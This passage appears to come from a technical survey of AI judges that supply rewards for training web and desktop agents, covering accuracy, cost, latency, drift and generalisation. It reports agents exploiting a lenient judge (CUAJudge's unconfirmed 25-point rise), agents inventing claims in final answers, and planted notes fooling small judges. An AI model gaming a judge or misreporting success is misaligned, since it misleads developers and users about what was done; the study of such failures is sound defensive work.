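| SeekJudge-9B | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

(OS-Themis is another model-based judge, which divides the work among several critics.) Over the six comparisons, agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher than those trained with the checks. This is surprising because the agents trained with the checks were also evaluated with them.

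Only the Chrome tasks are web browsing, and there SeekJudge's lead was 3.5 points with UI-TARS and 6.1 with Qwen. The task sets are small: 23 for training and 23 for testing in Chrome, 24 and 23 in Impress, and 12 and 12 for the operating system. The 3.3-point lead could be due to chance. Wan and colleagues give it a standard error of 1.15 points, but they estimated the variation between runs from only three pairs of repeated runs. With so few, the 95% margin is about 3.7 points, rather than the 2.3 that this standard error would usually imply. That margin also doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

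If the lead is real, one possible reason is that agents trained with the checks fitted the few training tasks too closely, since they had the highest success on those tasks. Another is that SeekJudge gives graded scores, which can rank eight attempts that all fail the check. Wan and colleagues tested the effect of grading with UI-TARS on Impress. Test success was 30.4% with the checks, 35.9% with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge, 33.6% with its continuous score, and 38.8% with the full reward, which includes step scores. The pass-or-fail version therefore beat the checks without any grading, though single runs vary by about 2 points and the order among the SeekJudge versions is uncertain.

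SeekJudge also relied partly on the rules, because Wan and colleagues had calibrated its reward on about 1,000 attempts labeled by OSWorld's checks. CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no such calibration and gave only pass-or-fail verdicts. To see how much the calibration mattered, Wan and colleagues replaced it with one fitted on their offline benchmarks, which included no attempts by the agent being trained. Test success was 36.5%, against 38.8% with the original calibration and 30.4% with the checks. SeekJudge kept most of its lead over the checks, but they ran this test only with UI-TARS on Impress.

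### How much of the reward is real

In the runs with Qwen3-VL-8B, Wan and colleagues graded every training attempt twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's checks. They then subtracted the rise in the checks' pass rate from the rise in the judge's pass rate to get the improvement that appears only in the judge's grades. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of task.

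| Judge | Rise in judged success | Rise by the checks | Unconfirmed rise | Judge minus checks, start | Judge minus checks, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the checks at the start of the run and far more lenient than them by the end. A developer who had tested it only on the untrained agent's attempts would have seen little danger of false passes. The training reward also looked good, rising by 30 points, but the agent's success on held-out tasks, averaged over both starting models, was lower after all 75 training steps than after the first 15.

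The formula for expected reward helps to interpret the unconfirmed rise. If t and f stay fixed and the checks are right, the judged success rate exceeds the true one by

f + (t − f)p − p = f − (1 − t + f)p

As the agent improves, p rises and this difference falls or stays the same. Random errors at a constant rate would therefore give an unconfirmed rise of zero or less. A positive value means the judge's error rates changed during the run or the checks were wrong.

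Errors in the rule-based checks could explain SeekJudge's 4.2 points. These checks miss many real successes, so some of the improvement they didn't confirm may have been genuine. To account for the 4.2 points, they would need to miss about three in ten of the new successes. For CUAJudge, they would need to miss five in six, which isn't plausible.

OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but it passed far fewer attempts than the checks throughout, and its Qwen agents did worse on average than those trained with the checks. A very strict judge can leave an agent with little to learn from even as it prevents most exploitation, so the hacking measure is useful only alongside the agent's success on tasks that the judge doesn't score.

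### Retraining the judge as the agent changes

A student judge is trained on attempts by earlier agents, but the agent it grades keeps changing. In the main run by Yang and colleagues, for example, the average attempt shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The distilled judge handled this change, probably because its training data included attempts made during online training. However, its measured agreement with GPT-4.1 is an average over different stages, so agreement could have declined near the end without the average showing it.

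Yang and colleagues don't report retraining the judge, and the WebRL and SeekJudge runs also used fixed judges. These runs show that an agent can train successfully with a fixed judge, for 75 steps in one case and about 90 in another. None of them compares a fixed judge with a retrained one, so they don't show how much better a retrained judge would have done. The growing gap with CUAJudge is the clearest evidence that a fixed judge can become unreliable within a single run.

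Retraining the student on new verdicts from the teacher can correct it if it has started to pass a kind of failure that the teacher would reject. But if the teacher also accepts a full cart as a purchase, its labels for the agent's new attempts will repeat the mistake. The developer then has to change the teacher's instructions or use a different teacher, and only human labels will show that this is necessary.

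Before deciding whether to retrain, a developer could therefore have the teacher regrade a sample of the attempts that the student passed. Regrading 200 at each of ten points in the run would take 2,000 verdicts, under 5% of the 43,200 in a typical run by Yang and colleagues. That would usually be enough to notice if the share of passes that the teacher rejects had doubled from 10% to 20%. People would need to grade some of the same attempts to catch mistakes that the teacher and student both make. Lone passes on hard tasks deserve extra attention, because many of them may be false and GRPO weights them most heavily.

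Replacing the judge partway through training also changes what the reward measures. If the new judge is stricter, the training reward will drop even though the agent is no worse, and rewards from before and after the switch won't be comparable. Grading a fixed set of old attempts with both judges would show how much of the change comes from the judge. In WebRL, the new judge would also have to regrade the replay buffer, or the agent would keep learning from the old judge's false passes.

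## Query cost and waiting time during training

A student judge costs money before it grades a single training attempt, because the developer has to pay for teacher labels and then for fine-tuning. Whether it saves anything depends on what the teacher would have charged for the run. For N verdicts, that is

bill = N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the input includes both text and screenshots.

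A typical run by Yang and colleagues needs 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 and costs about $545.50, or 1.26 cents a call. They don't report the tokens per call, but the price allows a rough estimate. GPT-4.1 costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. A rationale of about 140 words is roughly 200 output tokens, which cost 0.16 cents. The other 1.1 cents, most of the cost of a call, would pay for about 5,500 input tokens for the judge's instructions, the action history and three screenshots.

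About half of these 43,200 verdicts never contribute to an update. The run has 90 iterations, each using 48 groups of five attempts, so it uses 21,600 verdicts. That is exactly half the number of calls, which may therefore be an estimate rather than a count. Most of the unused verdicts are for groups that training discards because every attempt got the same reward. The developer still has to pay for these verdicts because it can't identify such groups without them.

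### The fee beside the GPU bill

The same run took about 300 hours on B200s, Nvidia's data-center GPUs. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the rental price of a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. By late November it was $9.52, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Large cloud providers charge more for on-demand use. *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (Spheron, 2026) lists Amazon's June rate as about $14.24 an hour.

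| B200 price per hour | 300 GPU-hours | Judge's share of the combined bill |
|---|---|---|
| $2.31 (early March) | $693 | 44% |
| $4.95 (late April) | $1,485 | 27% |
| $9.52 (late November) | $2,856 | 16% |
| $14.24 (Amazon, June) | $4,272 | 11% |

Yang and colleagues published in June, so the April price is probably closest to the value of their GPU time. At that price, the fee for querying the teacher was a noticeable cost but not the main one, and its share of the total cost has fallen since. A group that can rent B200s for 300 hours can usually afford GPT-4.1 as well. The fee matters more to a university lab with free time on its own cluster, because it may be the lab's largest cash expense.

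### When a student pays for itself

Yang and colleagues say their distilled judge saves roughly $545.50 per experiment. That is the full cost of querying the teacher, so the figure leaves out the cost of the student. At the same price per call, labeling the 12,500 training attempts would have cost about $158, and fine-tuning and serving the student also cost money.

Yang and colleagues don't report the cost of fine-tuning their judge, but Wan and colleagues report that training SeekJudge-9B, a judge of similar size, took about 41 hours on eight RTX A6000 cards, or 328 GPU-hours. At $0.133 an hour, the lowest rate for that card on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, this would cost $44. Eight cards in one reliable machine would probably cost more, so the high estimate below uses four times that rate. Both estimates may be too high for Yang and colleagues' judge, because SeekJudge-9B was trained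 on more than three times as many samples.

Serving costs depend on how the developer pays for the GPU. Wan and colleagues use a public rate of $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for a model of this size. With 5,500 tokens in and 200 out, a verdict costs 0.026 cents and a whole run costs $11. The high estimate assumes the developer rents an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, for the judge alone. If the agent trains on eight B200s, the run lasts about 37.5 hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, so renting the H100 for the run costs about $132.

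| Cost in the first run | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 teacher labels | $158 | $158 |
| Fine-tuning | $44 | $175 |
| Serving | $11 | $132 |
| Student, total | $213 | $465 |
| GPT-4.1 as the judge | $546 | $546 |

The number of runs needed to break even is

(labels + fine-tuning) / (teacher's fee per run − serving cost per run)

which comes to 0.4 on the low estimate and 0.8 on the high one. The student therefore pays for itself within the first run, but it saves only $80 to $330. If building and testing it takes $2,000 of someone's working time, the developer breaks even only in the fifth or sixth run.

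Most projects need several runs. Yang and colleagues compare about fifteen versions of their training method. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge in all of them would cost about $8,200 in fees, compared with $370 to $2,300 for a student. The GPU time for fifteen full runs would cost about $43,000 at the late November price, so the student would cut the combined bill by 12% to 15%, which is worthwhile but not enough to make an unaffordable project affordable.

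Having GPT-4.1 regrade 2,000 attempts during a run to check the student for drift adds only about $25. Human checking is far more expensive. Careful labeling took 47 minutes per trajectory in *OSReward*, and at that rate checking 100 attempts would take 78 hours. A developer should do some human checking whichever judge supplies the rewards.

### Longer attempts and newer teachers

If the judge always gets three screenshots, a longer attempt adds only text to its input. At about 60 tokens of history per step, 40 more steps would add half a cent to the cost of each verdict, or about $200 to the cost of a training run.

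Giving the judge every screenshot costs far more. CUAJudge, which puts all the images into one input, needs about 80,000 tokens for an attempt with 52 images. At GPT-4.1's price, that is 16 cents a verdict and $6,900 a run. Attempts that long would also need more GPU time. If the GPU bill grew in proportion to the number of steps, it would reach about $13,000 at the late November price. Judge fees would then be about a third of the total, which is enough to be a real constraint.

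The choice of teacher matters just as much. The next table prices 43,200 verdicts at OpenAI's standard rates from autumn 2026, again with 5,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens per verdict. Many newer models also reason before they answer, and the developer pays for that reasoning as output, so the last column adds 1,000 reasoning tokens per verdict. Actual token counts vary between models.

| Teacher | Input / output price per million tokens | One run | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per verdict |
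|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $2,808 | $4,968 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1,123 | $1,987 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $579 | $1,097 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 / $8 | $544 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2 | $77 | $163 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $58 | $110 |

With Astra as the teacher, a student saves thousands of dollars in the first run. With Luna, it saves at most about $100 a run on serving, and a dedicated H100 would usually cost more than Luna. With any teacher, the 12,500 training labels cost 29% of what the teacher would charge for the 43,200 verdicts in one run. The student saves money in the first run if fine-tuning and serving it cost less than the remaining 30,700 verdicts. On the estimates above, this requires a teacher that charges at least 0.2 to 1 cent per verdict.

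Cheap hosted models are thus a serious alternative to distillation if they judge well enough and don't pass many failed attempts. Yang and colleagues didn't test Luna, but a developer could do so with 500 verdicts for about a dollar.

### Where the waiting happens

At each step of an attempt, the policy uses its GPUs to read the page and write an action. The GPUs then have no work for that attempt while the browser carries out the action and loads the next page. The judge starts when the attempt ends. GRPO needs all of a group's rewards before it can compute any advantage in the group, so one late verdict delays five attempts.

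OpenWebRL keeps the agent browsing until enough groups have mixed rewards, which the software can't check until the judge has graded them. Slow verdicts therefore delay both the decision to stop collecting and the update.

Running many attempts at once hides much of this delay. Yang and colleagues keep 80 to 100 browsers open, so the GPUs can work on one attempt while another waits for a page. A verdict on an attempt that finishes early adds no delay if other attempts are still running. Judging in parallel matters even more than judging quickly. Each iteration needs about 480 verdicts, which at five seconds each would take 40 minutes one at a time but only 30 seconds with 80 running at once.

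If the teacher is hosted, its provider limits how far a developer can take this. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists five usage tiers, and customers move up as they send more requests and spend more. The table shows the shortest time in which a customer on each tier could get 480 verdicts from a judge given three screenshots and from one given 52.

| Tier | Tokens per minute | 5,700 tokens per verdict | 80,000 tokens per verdict |
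|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 91 minutes | Not possible |
| 2 | 450,000 | 6 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 3 | 800,000 | 3.4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 1.4 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 5 | 30,000,000 | 5 seconds | 77 seconds |

An iteration in OpenWebRL would last about 25 minutes on eight GPUs. From tier 2 upward, the rate limit would hardly slow a judge that gets three screenshots, though a short queue could still form if many attempts ended at once. A judge that gets every screenshot would need tier 4 or 5.

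When a call fails or takes too long, Yang and colleagues can exclude the attempt from the update instead of giving it a reward of zero. This is sensible because a zero would penalize the policy for a network problem.

Hosted models also have a slower, cheaper mode. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists a 50% discount for customers who can wait up to 24 hours for results, and OpenAI's batch prices are also half its standard ones. This mode suits labeling a training set, and would reduce the cost of the student's labels from $158 to $79. It is impractical during reinforcement learning, because each of the 90 iterations could wait up to a day. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-4.1 costs 75% more than the standard mode and would raise the bill for a run to about $950.

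### Judging while the agent browses

SeekJudge requires more processing per verdict than a judge that makes a single call. For a 30-step attempt, its Ground and Condense roles must each process all 30 steps before Seek can read the timeline. If this processing starts only after the attempt ends, the trainer has to wait for it.

But most of it doesn't depend on how the attempt ends. Wan and colleagues therefore start it early, in a scheme they call rollout overlap:

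1. The policy chooses an action. The training software sends the action and the current screenshot to the judge's server and carries on without waiting for a reply.
2. While the environment carries out the action, Ground uses the idle GPU time to write its entry for the timeline.
3. When the next screenshot arrives, Condense adds its entry while the agent is already working on its next step.
4. When the attempt ends, the timeline is nearly complete. Only the exchange between Seek and Analyze and the final scoring remain.

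Screenshots and actions can reach the server in any order, and the server sorts them. The training software doesn't have to keep track of the judge's progress, which makes it easier to add the judge to an existing system.

Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the overlap and measured the time per interaction round. They define overhead as time not spent on the agent's or environment's work, and most of it is spent waiting for the judge.

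| Seconds per round | Total, judging afterwards | Total, with overlap | Overhead, judging afterwards | Overhead, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 61.0 | 46.6 | 24.1 | 8.1 |
| Impress | 55.3 | 48.0 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| Operating system | 59.2 | 51.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Average | 58.5 | 48.8 | 18.3 | 7.9 |

Overhead fell by 57% on average and total time by 17%. Total time fell less because the agent and its environment still took about 40 seconds a round. In the operating system tasks, total time fell by 7.4 seconds but overhead by only 4.0, so nearly half of that reduction must have come from something else, perhaps variation between runs. The Chrome result is clearer and is also the closest to web browsing.

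Their training runs lasted about a day on eight A100 GPUs. The overlap would have saved four to five hours if browsing took up the whole day, and somewhat less if updates took up much of the day.

Other judges can use the same idea if part of their work concerns individual steps. CUAJudge, for instance, could pick out a task's key requirements before the attempt ends. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B would gain little, because its single call needs the last screenshots.

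### What SeekJudge's cost figures assume

Wan and colleagues compared the costs of four judges on the same 43 cases. SeekJudge was the cheapest at every trajectory length and needed the least context. For an attempt with 52 images, its largest single input was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. If the trends continue, CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token context at about 90 images, OS-Themis at about 160 and SeekJudge at about 700.

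The cost ranking depends on two choices. The first is to charge for tokens instead of GPU time. Wan and colleagues reason that charging for GPU time would penalize a judge just because its software runs requests one after another. Charging for tokens is a fair way to compare methods, but a team that rents a GPU by the hour also pays for it while it is idle. Idle time is the main reason the serving estimates above range from $11 to $132.

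The second concerns caching. When a judge makes several calls about one attempt, each call tends to repeat the text of the one before, and the server can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Wan and colleagues don't count repeated input. For Seek, they count only the longest input in each case. Their server logs support this, since each call reused all of the previous one. The count for CUAJudge isn't reduced, because its main judgment is a single call.

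A hosted service might give a smaller discount for repeated text. OpenAI charges 10% of the normal price for cached input to GPT-5-mini and 25% for GPT-4.1. If Seek made eight calls of up to 12,000 tokens each, with repeated text billed at 10% of the normal price, its input cost could rise by as much as 70%. SeekJudge would still be far cheaper than the most expensive judge in the comparison, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which cost about a hundred times as much.

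Wan and colleagues describe their system as hundreds of times cheaper than Codex, a large closed model. Codex works as an agent and can make many calls for each attempt, so that ratio doesn't apply to every large judge. At their rates and with equal token counts, a 9B model is about 48 times cheaper than GPT-4.1.

### Designing around the cost

Most of the judge's fee pays for input, so the easiest way to reduce it is to limit the screenshots sent to the judge, which can also make a small judge more accurate. The number of screenshots given to the agent affects the budget more. When Yang and colleagues gave the policy the last two screenshots instead of one, training time rose from about 240 GPU-hours to 400, and the agent performed no better. At the late November price, the extra 160 hours would cost $1,500, almost three times the fee for GPT-4.1.

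A majority vote of three GPT-4.1 verdicts would raise the fee for each training run from $546 to about $1,640. The same vote on the student's 12,500 training labels would cost $473, which the developer would pay only once. This is a good reason to use several verdicts for labeling and a single one during training.

A compromise that takes fewer calls is to request a second verdict only when a group has a single pass, which GRPO weights most heavily. Each group of five would then need at most one extra call, raising the total by at most 20%.

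Fewer attempts per task also mean fewer verdicts. Using groups of eight instead of five would require 60% more verdicts for 48 groups. Smaller groups are less likely to be mixed, meaning that they contain both a success and a failure, but they can still produce more mixed groups per verdict. If the policy completes a task 10% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, 41% of groups of five are mixed, compared with 57% of groups of eight. Per 100 verdicts, that is 8.2 mixed groups of five or 7.1 of eight. However, larger groups give a better estimate of the average reward.

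The judge's fee probably shouldn't decide this choice, though, because GPU time costs more. At the late November price, each of the 54,000 attempts in OpenWebRL used about 5.3 cents of GPU time, around four times the judge's fee for a verdict.

### Keeping the same judge

Another advantage of a local judge is that its owner decides when it changes. With a hosted model, a developer can request a dated version, called a snapshot, whose behavior OpenAI says will remain consistent. But OpenAI eventually shuts snapshots down and stops accepting requests for them through the standard API. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on June 11, 2026, that it would remove older GPT-5 and o3 snapshots from its API on December 11.

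Six months is long enough to finish a training run, but too short for other researchers to repeat it a year later. Anyone with a student judge's weights can still run the judge then, regrade old attempts, and compare new agents with old ones under the same reward.

Distilling into a small hosted model wouldn't provide this, and new users can no longer do it at OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service.

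A fixed judge makes only part of the experiment repeatable. OpenWebRL trains on live websites, which will have changed by the time someone repeats the run, and its final scores still come from GPT-4o and o4-mini. The teacher may also no longer be available when someone needs to retrain the student, so a developer should keep the teacher's labels and rationales and the screenshots they refer to.

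## Judging on websites the model has not seen

A student judge trained on attempts from one set of websites may have to grade attempts on others. Whether it works there depends on how the new attempts differ from those in its training data.

### Four ways an attempt can be new

Suppose a student model learned to judge whether orders went through on one simulated shopping site, where every completed purchase ends on a page that says "Thank you for your purchase" and gives an order number.

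The mildest change is a new trajectory on a site from the student's training data. The agent finds the cereal with the search box instead of the category menu, but the order still ends on the same page, so only the route is new to the student.

A new task on a known site can reverse the correct verdict for the same page. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the instruction is to add a pair of brown Birkenstock clogs to the cart. Stopping at the cart completes that task but would fail the cereal order. A student model that has learned to associate cart pages with failure would misjudge this, so it has to compare the page with the instruction.

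On a new site, the student also has to work out what the page means. Another shop might confirm an order with "You're all set, arriving Thursday" and no order number. Its review page might list the item, the address and the total above a button labeled "Place order". The review page looks much more like the confirmation page in the training data than the shop's real confirmation does, but it appears before the order has gone through. Telling the two apart takes general knowledge of online checkouts, which a small model probably gets more from its original training than from a few thousand verdicts.

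What the student learned from a site can become wrong when the site changes. If a shop starts asking customers to approve each payment by phone, the "Thank you" page may appear while the order is still pending. The student was trained on many such pages labeled as successes, so it may miss the new line about approval. Such changes are common. Nearly half of the Mind2Web tasks that Xue and colleagues sampled were invalid or had an outdated solution, partly because of redesigns and removed features.

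Errors that cluster on one site can harm training even when the student's average accuracy is high. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which often stay on one site. If the student rejects every attempt on the new shop, the agent learns nothing there. If it accepts attempts that end on the review page and rejects those that reach the real confirmation, the agent learns to stop before ordering, even if the student is right on 95% of attempts across all sites.

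### What each test held out

Researchers have tested small judges on data they call "held-out" or "out-of-domain", but either term can refer to any of the four kinds of novelty.

| Judge | Test | New in the test | Shared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL reward model | WebArena-Lite | Attempts and tasks | The same five sites |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | 500 attempts from OpenWebRL | Attempts | Agent, record format and teacher, and probably tasks and sites |
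| WebJudge-7B | Online-Mind2Web | Three of the six agents | The same 300 tasks on 136 sites |
| SeekJudge-9B | AgentRewardBench | Tasks | Web environments |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | WebArena | Attempts and tasks | WebArena's sites |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | AgentRewardBench | Tasks, agents, record format and labels, and probably most sites | Little |
| World State Model | AgentRewardBench and office software | Tasks and labels, and most sites or programs | Little |

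The 500 attempts from OpenWebRL are probably the weakest test of how the student judges unseen websites. The main training run made about 54,000 attempts at roughly 2,200 tasks. If the student's 12,500 training attempts were a random sample of these, they would include the average task almost six times, and nearly every test attempt would repeat a task from the training data. Yang and colleagues don't report separating the training and test attempts by task or by site. They also removed tasks on obscure or unstable websites before training, so neither set is likely to include many of the sites where a judge would have the least information.

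SeekJudge-9B's training data shares no task goals with AgentRewardBench, but its web trajectories came from the same environments. Those made up only about 5% of the trajectories, so the model learned to judge mostly from phone and desktop tasks. Its good score on AgentRewardBench is therefore some evidence that the skill transfers from phones and desktops to the web, but not that it transfers to new websites.

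OS-Shepherd's training set includes no tasks or trajectories from WebArena's test set, but Sun and colleagues collected some of the training data by running agents on WebArena's self-hosted sites, so the student had trained on those sites. The phone data came from an environment built around AndroidWorld, a benchmark they also use for testing. For their own benchmark, they checked that none of the instructions appeared in the training data, but the same sites could still appear in both.

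AgentRewardBench is the most demanding test in the table, but little of it takes place on the open web. Most of its tasks run on self-hosted sites or on ServiceNow, a business software platform. Only the 33 tasks from AssistantBench, a set of questions that require searching the internet, send agents to ordinary websites. According to Lù and colleagues, the agents visited 66 domains while attempting them. Judges pass few of these attempts, so OpenWebRL-Judge-8B's 80% precision on them could mean four correct passes out of five. The attempts also make up only about a tenth of the benchmark, so a student could judge poorly on most unfamiliar websites and still get a respectable overall score.

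### Separating the site from everything else

OpenWebRL-Judge-8B had an F1 of 92.1% on its own project's attempts and 72.7% on AgentRewardBench. Several things besides the websites differed between the two tests, so the 19-point drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar websites alone.

The agents were different, and some of their actions had no exact equivalent in the format the student had learned. The student also lacked most of the browser feedback it normally receives after each action. The labels came from experts instead of GPT-4.1. Because the student had been trained to match GPT-4.1, the new labels would probably have lowered its score even on familiar sites.

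Yang and colleagues consider the AgentRewardBench result a lower bound on the student's performance because the feedback was missing and the actions were approximate. That is plausible for those two changes, and they could test it by removing the feedback from their own 500 attempts and grading them again. The sites and agents would stay the same, so the size of any drop would show how much the format matters.

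The student's F1 of 72.7% also looks less alarming beside the scores of general models. GPT-4o, given the final screenshot, has an F1 of 73.7% on the same benchmark. The student has higher precision than GPT-4o (72.8% against 68.1%) but lower recall (72.5% against 80.3%). GPT-4o is ahead on both F1 and recall in the OpenWebRL paper's table, although the paper describes the student's as the best overall. The comparison doesn't include GPT-4.1, the student's teacher, so we can't tell how far the student fell behind it.

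The results for individual benchmarks don't point to the site as the main problem either.

| Precision | OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| VisualWebArena | 67.0% | 60.7% |
| WebArena | 73.5% | 69.9% |
| WorkArena | 82.9% | 93.8% |
| WorkArena++ | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The student trails GPT-4o only on WorkArena. It leads by almost 15 points on WorkArena++, which uses the same ServiceNow software for harder tasks, so the visual difference between ServiceNow's pages and the consumer websites the student learned on can't explain both results. The counts are also small. The student's 82.9% would fit 29 correct passes out of 35.

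WebJudge-7B's results are similarly hard to interpret. Its precision is 3.7 points lower on WebArena, and 20 points lower on WorkArena++, than when o4-mini both picks the screenshots and gives the verdict. The success rates that Xue and colleagues report imply that, with o4-mini choosing the screenshots, the judge passed 10 WorkArena++ attempts, 9 of them correctly. With the 7B model, it passed 20, 14 of them correctly. The 7B model therefore led to five more false passes, but also five more correct ones.

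WebJudge-7B's lower score on the 500 attempts from OpenWebRL is weak evidence of how well it generalizes, because that test favors the judge trained with the same agent, format and teacher.

Labeling standards can also differ enough that a verdict correct under one is wrong under another. Suppose an agent doing the earlier national park task answers "Acadia" from memory. The instructions for OpenWebRL-Judge-8B allow it to consider information missing from the screenshots if it is consistent with them and the action history. The annotators for Sun and colleagues had to fail any answer that the agent hadn't found or checked on the site, even a correct one. A student that learned one rule would lose accuracy under the other even if it read every page correctly.

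The World State Model offers the best evidence that a small judge can handle unfamiliar material, because it can be compared with its teacher, GPT-4o, on the same test. It trained only on attempts in Chrome, yet its precision nearly matched GPT-4o's on AgentRewardBench and was almost as high on professional and office software. If it had only memorized how a few pages look, it would probably have fallen much further behind. But changing the program or benchmark changes other things too, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar website either.

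### From one platform to another

Sun and colleagues compared judges with the rule-based checks of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checks on nearly 90% of AndroidWorld's phone tasks. They came within about 6 points of that on WebArena and did much worse on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Every judge, large or small, agreed with the checks most often on AndroidWorld and least often on OSWorld, which suggests that the ranking depends more on the platforms and their checks than on the judges' training.

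OS-Shepherd-9B was among the best judges on WebArena and beat all the general open models, including one about 44 times its size. On AndroidWorld and OSWorld, it and the 35-billion-parameter OS-Shepherd model were the best open judges. The untrained 9B model did worse on WebArena than a judge that marks every attempt as a failure.

Part of the improvement on WebArena comes from stricter judging. Suppose one judge passes 95% of successes and rejects 65% of failures, while a stricter one gets 80% of each right. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%, which is the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures. But if only a quarter of attempts succeed, the lenient judge is right 72.5% of the time and the strict one 80%. Sun and colleagues report that training made OS-Shepherd-9B catch more failures on these benchmarks and recognize somewhat fewer successes, with balanced accuracy roughly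 unchanged. The student's resistance to false claims therefore carries over to new tasks, but its ability to tell successes from failures on those tasks may not have improved much.

### A test that would isolate the site

None of these evaluations changes the site while keeping the agent, format and labels the same. This test would be fairly easy to run because Xue and colleagues have already collected human verdicts on about 1,800 attempts across Online-Mind2Web's 136 sites.

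A developer could divide the sites into five groups, train a student on a teacher's verdicts for four of them, and test it on the fifth. Repeating this for each group would give every attempt a verdict from a student that was not trained on its site. The developer would then repeat the procedure with the tasks divided at random, so the training data would usually include other tasks from the same site. Comparing the two verdicts on each attempt would largely cancel out differences in difficulty between sites. The comparison should cover both recall and the share of failures that the student passes.

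Errors on the same site tend to go together, because one misread confirmation page affects every order there. With n attempts in total, m attempts per site and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same site, the attempts carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 13 attempts per site and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,800 attempts are worth about 820. That would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points on an accuracy of 85%. If the same number of attempts came from only 15 sites, as in WebVoyager, they would be worth about 140, with a margin of 6 points. A test of new sites therefore needs many sites more than it needs many attempts on each.

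Self-hosted websites would allow an even cleaner test of a changed site. A developer could give WebArena's shop a new theme, reword its confirmation page and replay the same orders. The correct verdicts would stay the same, so any increase in the student's errors would come from the new appearance. The developer could also add a final approval step to test whether the student wrongly counts an order as complete when the agent stops at the old last page.

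### Errors on unfamiliar pages

Lù and colleagues tested general models that had no special training in judging the sites they graded. The models' mistakes therefore give some idea of what goes wrong on unfamiliar pages, and a student model can inherit many of these mistakes from its teacher.

Missed constraints are the most common problem. Xue and colleagues traced 57.7% of the failures of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, to filters and sorting. To catch them, a judge has to notice whether the agent applied the right filter, which may appear as a ticked box on one site and a small label above the results on another. A judge can miss errors of position just as easily. In one case, the instruction asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. In its reasoning, the agent described this product as the right one, and the judge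 agreed.

Large models also accept incomplete tasks. This error accounted for at least 48% of the mistakes of every judge that Sun and colleagues tested. They also built a harder set of 284 trajectories, most of which their annotators had disagreed on. On that set, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 69.7% of the failures, OS-Shepherd-9B 57.6%, GPT-4o 17.2% and an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B 8.2%. The small trained model, OS-Shepherd-9B, thus caught more than three times as many failures as GPT-4o.

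The opposite error is to reject a real success because the last page doesn't clearly confirm it, or because the agent took an unexpected route. Sun and colleagues found both among the judges' mistakes. An unfamiliar confirmation page like "You're all set" makes this error more likely, and a student model trained to be strict may be especially prone to it.

Sometimes the evidence a judge needs is on an earlier page. A site may hide its filter panel once the results load, so the last page doesn't show which filters the agent chose. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method of Pan and colleagues, which uses only the last screenshot, agreed with people on 85.0% of attempts by an agent called Agent-E. Agreement fell to 71.7% for Operator, whose attempts often run to more than 100 screenshots. WebJudge, which selects screenshots from the whole attempt, reached 86.0% and 81.8% with the same model. Large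 judges therefore also have trouble when they don't get the right page. Small judges can also become less accurate when given many screenshots, unless they are trained for it.

A judge that can't interpret a page may rely more on the agent's account of it. None of these studies measured that directly, but Sun and colleagues found that judges depend heavily on text when they grade web tasks. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy several times as much on web tasks as it did on average. Much of this reliance is reasonable, since the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed earlier. But it may also lead a judge to accept false claims, and Subramanian's tests with planted notes showed that some small models are much easier to mislead than large ones.

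WebJudge deals with this by ignoring the agent's final answer, which Xue and colleagues found often contains invented claims. But a judge's input needs to include what the agent told the user. In an example from Lù and colleagues, an agent had to find the shortest driving time from an animal shelter to a park in Pittsburgh. The agent brought up the time on the screen but reported that the task was impossible. The judge passed the attempt because the time was visible. A judge that ignores final answers could make the same mistake unless the action history shows what the agent reported.

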